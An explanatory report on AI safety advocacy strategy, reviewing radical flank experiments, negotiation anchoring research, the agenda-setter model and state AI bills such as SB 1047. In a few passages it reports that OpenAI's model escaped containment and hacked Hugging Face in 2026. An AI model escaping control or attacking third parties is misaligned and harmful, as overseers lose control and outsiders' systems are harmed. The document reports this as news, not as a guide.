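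ControlAI could help settle how much its own work contributed, because it knows when it briefed each British lawmaker and when each one signed. If most signed soon after a briefing, at a similar rate before and after July 2026, advocacy would deserve much of the credit. The incidents would be the better explanation if signatures rose sharply after them, including among lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed months earlier without success.

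## Whether bold demands help or harm moderate ones

In the invented example comparing two campaigns, the value of campaigning for a halt depended heavily on whether it made a reporting law easier or harder to pass. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the term whether the extreme wing helps or harms the moderates. How radical a group is depends on how legitimate outsiders find its aims, language and tactics.

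### Contrast and association

A bold demand could help a moderate one by contrast. A senator who has just read a bill that would imprison people for building superintelligence may think a yearly audit is mild. The bold demand could also hurt the moderate one by association, if the senator decides that the same people are behind both and sees the audit as a first step towards the ban. One person can react in both ways at once, so a survey usually measures only the net effect.

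Researchers who expect contrast to outweigh association think the moderate group will look less radical beside the extreme one, so people will feel they have more in common with the moderates and support them more. Association would instead make the moderate group look more radical.

### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

The most useful experiments for AI safety advocates separate what a group asks for from how it behaves. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. They randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to eating animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone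 then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

A second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. Depending on the version people read, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the second, moderate group under each version.

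| The other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, averaged over both demands. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Radical demands had no significant effect on that support in either experiment.

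The second row is closest to PauseAI, which asks for a halt and forbids its members to break the law. Support for the moderates was slightly higher there than in the first row, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the groups of participants were about equal in size, the true effect in the climate experiment is probably between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 6. So a radical demand made peacefully probably did the moderates little harm, but the evidence is too weak to be confident that it helped them.

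The radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused. Participants clearly noticed and disliked the radical demand, but they did not hold it against the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public learns more from what activists do than from their stated aims, which activists can word carefully. Another possible reason is that the tactics in these experiments were more extreme than the demands. In the climate experiment, people rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate tactics, but the radical demand only 26 points more radical than the moderate demand. Lawmakers may also react differently from the public, because they spend their time comparing proposals and may never see a protest.

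The gains were in support for a group, whereas advocates who talk about the Overton window usually want a policy to become more acceptable. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics made the moderate group more popular but did not change people's views on the wider issues.

### Replications and conflicting results

Most later experiments vary only tactics. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, told 485 people in Britain about a peaceful student group that wanted more green food on campus. When a second group harassed people and injured a guard, support for the peaceful group was 0.5 standard deviations higher than when both groups were peaceful. A similar experiment with 455 Americans and two anti-fracking groups found a difference of only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. In that experiment, comparison with a peaceful group reduced support for the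 violent one.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). That result makes an effect as large as 0.5 look doubtful. But the sample was too small to provide much evidence about an effect of 0.14, which takes about 1,600 people to detect reliably.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,698 people in Germany read a news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. Some read that the protesters stood in a park, and others that they blocked the street. The blockade cut support for the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. It did not change support for their demands, or how participants felt about Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group. The participants were more often male and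 more left-wing than Germans in general, but the results were similar in most subgroups.

Researchers disagree about whether disruptive protest hurts the cause as well as the protesters. In five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), extreme protests reduced support for the movement's central cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two later studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that found harm to the protesters' image but none to the wider movement. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can either strengthen or weaken moderate ones, and that harm seems more likely when there is violence.

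### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

These experiments used short descriptions, often of invented groups. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, an increase that would amount to about 1.75 million people across the country. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

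The study is more realistic than an experiment but gives weaker evidence of cause, because everyone in Britain could see the same news and there was no comparison group. A United Nations climate summit that month could have raised interest in environmental groups by itself. People who follow climate news closely might also have learned more about both organisations. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the researchers' summary, also mentions a trend towards polarisation, in which growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to falling support among people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups.

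Just Stop Oil is also an example of radical tactics more than of a radical demand. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas extraction, a far smaller request than an immediate end to fossil fuels. Its success in raising support for Friends of the Earth therefore gives little support to the idea that asking for a ban on superintelligence helps to pass an audit law. The group was also very well known, and most AI groups are not, so many people could not compare them with a more moderate group.

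### Keeping the two wings apart

People who think radicals help moderates and people who think they hurt them agree that radicals can help only if the public sees the two wings as separate. Simpson and colleagues gave the groups in their study different names and no connection, and had people read about one straight after the other, which they admit favours contrast. They expect that opponents could shrink the benefit, or turn it into harm, by persuading the public that the two groups are one.

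*They're going too far*, a preprint, reports a preregistered Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults. In the experiment, a radical climate group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them.

AI safety groups would find it hard to look separate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the field as deeply entangled with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning. Many of the field's leading figures speak at the same conferences and share donors. Leicht doubts that the wings can be kept distinct because of this overlap. Some organisations belong to both wings. The AI Futures Project, for example, supports mandatory testing and also wants a pause. Outsiders often lump everyone together. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon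 Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

Moderates can still distance themselves from particular words or actions. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". The centre said such statements did not reflect its values, and Sherman said he regretted the language.

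Moderates find it harder to distance themselves from a demand than from a tactic like arson, which anyone can sincerely condemn. A moderate who privately wants a halt would have to mislead people to condemn calls for one. The moderates best placed to benefit from contrast are therefore those who think a halt is a bad idea. The Alliance for Secure AI may have come close to distancing itself from a demand when it praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban.

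### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that on July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

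Reporters soon connected the suspect to PauseAI because he had posted in its public Discord forum. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". According to the group, he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had not attended its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

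These condemnations are the kind of distancing that helped moderates in Austria, but this time the groups with the maximal demand needed it. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that the attack had drawn attention to both organisations, although both said the suspect had never been a member. Transformer reported that OpenAI had earlier locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat supposedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators were using the firebombing to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist. If the public believed these commentators, moderate groups could suffer as well.

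According to The AI Daily Brief, Nate Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. Regardless of public opinion, a politician might then drop even a modest safety bill for fear of seeming to reward violence.

No one appears to have measured support for any AI safety group both before and after the attack, so its effect on moderates is unknown. Slingshot Strategies interviewed 1,087 adults for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) from March 23 to April 3, finishing a week before the attack. Two months after it, 66 percent of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) chose binding oversight over a ban on more powerful AI, while 21 percent chose the ban. Moderate regulation was evidently still popular, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so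 comparing them can't show whether support changed. Opinion was also already changing before the attack. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup survey from March in which young people had become much more negative about AI.

Other violence makes the effect harder to isolate. A few days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Many people may have associated both attacks with hostility to AI, whatever the attackers' motives. Some social media users cheered the attack on Altman's home, though such comments are a poor guide to what most people thought.

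Protests continued over the summer. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A month later, Krištopaitytė (2026) described a new effort by Anthropic to monitor its opponents in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, though nothing shows that the April attack prompted it.

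Researchers could still study the attack's effect by reminding a random half of survey participants about it, then asking everyone what they think of an audit law and of a moderate group such as Encode. Lower ratings among those who got the reminder would be direct evidence of association.

### Whether demands or events move the window

Lawmakers became more willing to discuss a pause or ban after advocates had spent three years asking for one, but also after models had become much more capable and escaped their containment. The order of events cannot show which mattered more. Bold demands may even be a result of this openness rather than its cause. Simpson and colleagues note that groups sometimes turn radical because moderates are already winning attention, which makes the radicals look like the cause of a success that came first. Sanders may similarly have proposed a ban because the idea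 had already become acceptable enough for a senator to propose.

Timing can at least rule out some explanations. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 nearly two weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their ban, so the announcement cannot have prompted the request. But people had been calling for a pause or ban since 2023, and those earlier calls may have influenced OpenAI's request.

There are also no known experiments on radical flanks in AI safety. The closest studies test messages. In a pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People are often poor judges of how much their own views have changed, and some participants may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

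Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most persuasive story began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's model escaping and hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The incident was real, but an advocate still had to tell the story and connect it to a request for safeguards. The result does not show how much the incident contributed, because it was only one part of the story.

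A better experiment would randomly divide people into four groups. One would read about a proposed ban on superintelligence, another about the Hugging Face attack, a third about both and the last about neither. All four groups would then rate how reasonable they found a law requiring yearly audits. If bold demands move the Overton window, people who read only about the ban should find the law more reasonable than people who read about neither. If events move it, the same should be true of people who read only about the attack. About 1,600 people would be enough to detect effects as small as those in Simpson's experiments. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the change lasted, which matters because the window is supposed to shift over years.

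Regular polls with identical questions could test the same thing outside an experiment, since advocates do not choose when incidents happen. If events matter, support for moderate rules should jump after an incident, and if bold demands matter, it should jump after a prominent call for a ban in a month with little other AI news. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is a fairly good test because it came well before the containment failures of 2026. The 2023 pause letter is a poor test because GPT-4 had come out only two weeks earlier.

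A group such as ControlAI could choose at random which lawmakers to brief first. Those still waiting would see the same news as those already briefed, so any difference in their support for an audit law or a ban would come from the briefings. To test whether the bold demand itself made the difference, the group would also have to ask some lawmakers for a ban and others for audits.

Demands and events may also reinforce each other. An incident could matter more if a politician already has a bill to respond with, and a bill could seem less extreme once something has gone wrong. The four-group experiment would show this if reading about both changed people's views by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Detecting an extra effect of the same small size would take about 6,400 people, four times as many.

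## What an opening position does in bargaining over a bill

Negotiators are often told to ask for more than they expect to get. In AI policy, an advocate who would be content with a yearly audit would open by demanding a pause, then settle for the audit. This differs from having a radical group that makes a moderate one look mild, because the same advocate makes both demands. Psychologists have tested the advice many times, mostly on people haggling over a price.

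### First offers and final prices

Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001) reports three negotiation experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements and offers towards it. In all three, whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. In *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge), Galinsky argues that a high first offer draws attention to reasons for a high price. Estate agents who saw a high list price noticed a house's spacious rooms and overlooked its small yard. He recommends making an aggressive first offer, except when the other side knows more.

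The advantage disappeared when the recipient of the offer concentrated on information inconsistent with it. A governor weighing an AI bill has plenty of such information because company lobbyists supply it.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made ambitious first offers got deals 1.14 standard deviations better than those who made moderate ones, a very large effect. But there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. One correction for this cut the figure to 0.56 and another to 0.32, while some methods found nothing to correct. The advantage of simply going first was much smaller, at 0.42, and several corrections reduced it to about zero.

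First offers also mattered less when people negotiated over more issues. Across all measures, the effect was 1.17 standard deviations when price was the only issue and 0.71 when there were three or more. An AI bill has many issues, including who it covers, what they must publish and who can sue. Anchoring is more likely to work on a single number within the bill, such as the maximum fine, than on the choice between an audit and a ban.

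Sentencing is closer to lobbying than a sale is. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. An outsider with no expertise and nothing to trade moved the decision by more than a third of the difference between the two demands. But a judge has to settle on a sentence, whereas a legislature can decline to pass anything.

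### A large request followed by a small one

In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied a related tactic that psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. Oliver Genschow describes the experiment in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists. Assistants asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. They first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing, these students agreed to the zoo trip much more often than the other students did.

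Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment 45 years later with 410 people at the University of Cologne. The table shows the share of people in each study who agreed to the zoo trip. The figures come from passages of the replication quoted in Hypothes.is' *27 Matching Annotations* (2021).

| What people heard first | 1975 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| A very large request | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
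| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The middle row shows that asking twice is not enough. Cialdini's explanation is that people feel they should return a concession, so when the assistant switches to a smaller request, they concede something too.

The average effect is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 between using the tactic and getting a yes, based on 89 comparisons. If about half of all the people asked say yes, the tactic raises agreement by roughly 14 percentage points. The correlation with what people actually did afterwards was only 0.08. That figure is more relevant here, because a legislator's promise of support matters little without the vote.

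An older review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the tactic worked only when the second request came soon after the first. An advocate who demands a ban might therefore benefit from offering an audit law later in the same meeting, but probably not from returning with an audit bill a year later.

### Offers that end the talks

Ambitious offers improve the deals people reach but make deals less likely. *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended people and caused them to walk away. Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious offers roughly doubled the odds of ending without a deal. This estimate comes from only seven studies, but none of the seven checks for publication bias found any.

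They then ran their own experiment, in which 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers. The opening price explained 32 percent of the variation in buyers' final offers and 21 percent of the variation in how likely they thought the talks were to fail. Buyers who faced higher prices were angrier and found the seller more unpleasant. Contrary to Galinsky's explanation, they reported thinking less about the plant's good points.

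Real sales show the same trade-off. ESMT Berlin (2023), a business school, describes a study of 26 million eBay negotiations in which lower opening bids reduced the price but raised the risk of no sale. The two sides usually do not meet in the middle, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023), although people who advise negotiators to ask for more often assume that they will. Backus, Blake, Larsen and a co-author, who studied over 25 million eBay negotiations, found that people often make offers halfway between the current positions. Both findings can be true. If a seller asks $100 and a buyer bids $60, the seller may come down to $80, the buyer may go up to $70, and the seller may accept. Each moved halfway, but the price is $10 below the middle of the opening offers.

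Experiments may understate the risk that bargaining breaks down. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks used in negotiation research and found that these tasks push participants towards agreement. In a legislature the pressure is often against agreement, since most bills fail.

### How a legislature differs from a sale

A buyer and a seller both lose something if a sale falls through, but when a bill fails, current law continues and anyone who prefers it has won. An AI company that wants no regulation can therefore ignore an advocate's opening demand instead of making a counteroffer.

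Committees, both chambers and usually a governor or president must approve a bill. A text halfway between the advocate's demand and the governor's preference is worthless if the governor will veto it. The advocate's approval is usually not required, so legislators may lose nothing if the advocate walks away from the talks.

Much of the bargaining is also public. A seller who comes down from $100 to $70 can forget the first figure, but a campaigner's demand for a ban stays online. Opponents can quote it against the milder bill, and supporters can see that the campaigner has settled for less.

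### Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what happens when one person or group, which they call the agenda setter, controls which proposal comes to a vote. If anyone can make a proposal, competition tends to produce the policy the median voter likes best. (Half of voters want more than the median voter and half want less.) If only the agenda setter can make one, voters must choose between that proposal and the status quo.

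Their main example is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. The superintendent has more power when the fallback is worse for voters. Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is $30 million and she judges budgets by their distance from it. If rejecting the proposal would leave the schools with nothing, she will accept anything up to $60 million, which is as far from her ideal as zero is. If rejection would leave them with $20 million, she will accept only up to $40 million. If it would leave them with $30 million or more, she will reject any increase.

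This could be checked in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit. The limit depended on each district's budget in 1916 and had grown by 6 percent a year since. In many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, those districts would spend more than districts with a high limit, because their voters faced a worse result if they rejected the board's proposal. They had not yet tested the prediction when they published the paper.

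The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that there is a single vote, that everyone knows what everyone else wants, and that nobody trades votes on one issue for votes on another. Romer and Rosenthal warned that legislatures offer more chances to make deals and draft alternatives than a referendum does. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

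Some of these simplifications may understate the setter's power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the policy the last vote left in place. When policies can vary in enough ways, the setter always gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original law was and even though the voters see what she is doing.

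### A governor at 15

In an invented example, the strictness of an AI bill runs from 0 (current law) to 100 (a ban). Everyone prefers whichever option is nearer their ideal, so a person whose ideal is x will accept any law up to 2x over current law. The median legislator's ideal is 30 and the governor's is 15. The legislature would pass a law as strict as 60, but the governor will sign nothing above 30, so 30 is the strictest law possible.

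Suppose an advocate opens by demanding 100. The governor compares the final bill with current law, and the demand affects neither, so the limit stays at 30 unless the demand changes what the governor wants. In a sale, by contrast, the other side might respond by moving partway toward the demand.

| Governor's ideal | Governor signs up to | Legislature passes up to | Strictest possible law |
|---|---|---|---|
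| 12 | 24 | 60 | 24 |
| 15 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 35 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

If the demand persuades the governor that AI is more dangerous and moves the governor's ideal to 20, the limit rises to 40. If it provokes opposition from companies and voters that moves the ideal to 12, the limit falls to 24. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the advocate gains 10 points or loses 6, so the demand is worth making if the chance of persuading the governor is above 37.5 percent. Each point the governor's ideal moves changes the limit by two, until the ideal passes 30 and the legislature becomes the obstacle.

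The demand could also matter if the bill's sponsor does not know where the governor's limit is. A cautious sponsor might guess that the governor's ideal is 10 and write a bill at 20. A bold demand that led the sponsor to go up to 30 would gain 10 points without changing the governor's mind. But if the sponsor went up to 35, the governor would veto the bill and the result would be 0. Going slightly over the limit would therefore lose 30 points, at least until the legislature tries again, compared with the 10 lost by stopping at 20.

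The example assumes that legislators cannot override the veto. If they could, a legislator whose vote completed the majority needed to override might matter more than the governor.

### Advocates who do not hold the pen

Drafting a bill does not give a group the power to decide which text comes to a vote. ControlAI drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, but the government, which controls most of Parliament's time, did not support it.

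In the example, a sponsor who wants the strictest possible law will propose 30. A sponsor whose ideal is 20 will propose 20, and if the governor's staff dictate the final text, the result will be 15. The result can therefore double, from 15 to 30, without anyone changing their mind about AI. Advocates may achieve more by finding a committed sponsor, and helping that sponsor learn what the governor would sign, than by raising their opening demand.

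They also need to know whose consent is hardest to get. In the example, moving the median legislator from 30 to 40 would look like a success but leave the limit at 30. A backlash among legislators would do no harm unless it pushed the median below 15. Advocates who judge a bold demand by counting friendly legislators can therefore easily misjudge its effect.

In California, some advocates can write a law themselves through a ballot initiative, which voters accept or reject and the governor cannot veto. Romer and Rosenthal point out that their model suits these initiatives. If the median voter's ideal were 30, advocates could win with a law at 60. But an initiative is a final offer, so if they put 100 on the ballot, they would get nothing.

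A believable threat of an initiative could also change the bargaining over an ordinary bill. If the governor were sure that voters would otherwise pass a law at 40, signing any bill up to 40 would be no worse for the governor than refusing. The advocate's demand would then influence the governor because it changed what would happen if the bill failed. If the advocate demanded 100 but had no way to enact it, the governor could still do nothing.

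### Bluffs and sincere demands

Two people at a hearing can demand a ban in the same words for different reasons. One would be satisfied with an audit law and hopes to get it by asking for more. The other wants a ban and would ask for it even if certain to lose. The first demand is a bluff, and the research on opening offers is mostly about demands of that kind.

An advocate whose ideal is 100 is still better off with a law at 30 than with no law, and legislators can work this out. They therefore have little reason to believe a threat to oppose the milder bill, unless the advocate thinks that passing it would make a stricter law harder to win later. Even if they believed the threat, it would matter only if the advocate could take votes away. If legislators loyal to the advocate defeated the bill, the governor would still refuse to sign anything above 30, and the result would be 0.

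Bluffing is also harder to repeat. The Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* warns that the tactic may lose its force over time if people detect it. *Winning a battle but losing the war* argues that aggressive anchoring can damage a negotiator's reputation, so that later counterparts bargain harder. Advocates return to the same legislators every year, but experiments reveal little about repeated bargaining, because 357 of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected came from one-off encounters.

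In AI policy, a bluff usually includes a claim about the danger. A seller who asks $100 for a $70 lamp has said nothing false about the lamp, but an advocate can hardly demand a ban convincingly without saying that nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. If the advocate then accepts yearly audits as a satisfactory settlement, officials may conclude that the warning, like the demand, was a negotiating tactic. An advocate who sincerely wants a ban can support the audit law without contradiction by calling it better than nothing and explaining why it is not enough.

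A sincere demand can still do harm, because opponents may react the same way whatever the motive. Its supporters accept that it will probably fail now, and hope that arguing for it will change what legislators and governors want over several years. Anchoring experiments that last an hour are poor evidence about whether that works.

The effect of a maximal demand depends largely on whether the advocate would let a moderate bill fail over it. Sanders and Casar put their ban in a separate bill, so Congress can reject it and still pass an audit law. If they insisted on adding the ban to an audit bill, a president who opposed the ban could veto both. In the example, a separate bill at 100 fails and the bill at 30 can still pass, provided the argument over the ban has not moved the governor below 15.

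## What the state bill campaigns show

In the invented bargaining example, a governor's preferences limited how strict an AI law could be. Advocates for four real state bills faced similar limits. California's governor vetoed the strictest of the four, SB 1047, in September 2024. A narrower California bill, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act became law in late 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

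The table compares SB 1047, as legislators sent it to the governor, with the three laws. The first column follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the last follows the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
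| Training threshold | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer above the threshold | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, be able to shut the model down, publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan | Publish and follow a safety plan |
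| Limit on release | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Only what the company's plan says | Only what the company's plan says | Only what the company's plan says |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
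| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a company whose model cost $100 million to train could have paid $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum in the three laws. But the state could have collected that money only if the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The later laws let a state fine a company simply for failing to publish its plan.

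### What SB 1047 asked for

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. Three groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. In an early version, a developer was exempt from most of the duties if it decided before training that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous ability. Under a later draft, the developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no such ability. In June 2024 an Assembly committee proposed removing this exemption, so that every developer above the threshold would have the same duties.

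Under the final bill, before training a model, the developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, and build a way to stop the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

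A developer did not need the state's permission to train or release anything. It judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could sue if it judged badly. The court would then consider, among other things, whether the company's safety plan was worse than those of rivals with similarly powerful models. That comparison would have given companies some reason to keep up with the most careful developer, even though competition often pushes them to move as fast as their rivals.

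The bill would not have applied to any model in use when the committee considered it. Its threshold was about ten times the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, according to the California Assembly analysis. The analysis called the requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and noted that the bill did not create a licence or ban models above a certain size.

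### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener made his largest concessions on August 15, 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Developers would face penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and they would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency. The bill also no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the remedies a court could order.

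Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for preventing catastrophes. Courts have applied reasonable care to accidents for centuries, so companies would have had a better idea of what it meant. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable. It attributed the change partly to critics misreading reasonable assurance as a demand for certainty, which the bill's text said it was not.

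Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed, instead of sending them only to the regulator. Auditors would have to follow binding rules and could face penalties for lying. The final bill set audits to begin in 2026, two years earlier than the version the Assembly committee analysed in June.

Anthropic influenced the amendments. In July it had said it might support the bill if it held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and did less to enforce standards beforehand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). After the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement (Fortune, 2024). Russell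 Wald of Stanford's institute for AI still opposed the bill. He thought the changes might please a couple of leading companies but did little for universities or developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

Opposition among legislators grew despite the concessions. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. When the softer bill came back from the Assembly in late August, the Senate passed it by 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition probably grew because companies and members of Congress had started to campaign against the bill.

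### Who opposed the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. On August 21, six days after the amendments, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it favoured federal regulation, fearing that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent away. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. No amendment to a state bill can meet an objection to state regulation itself.

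Other opponents disliked the bill's basic design. In the NetChoice *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Meta's state policy manager called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill on the day of the amendments, before the Assembly had voted. They included Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Ro Khanna, who by 2026 was calling for safety standards agreed with China. They argued that nobody could expect developers to control everything users did with a model, especially an open-source one, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy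 Pelosi also publicly opposed the bill.

Lofgren had already complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill was about engineered viruses and attacks on the power grid, and that "Terminator"-style existential risks were not its focus. He called its requirements "modest and straightforward" and added that Sam Altman had recommended something more invasive, a licence. OpenAI was therefore opposing a bill that required less than its chief executive had proposed to the Senate the year before.

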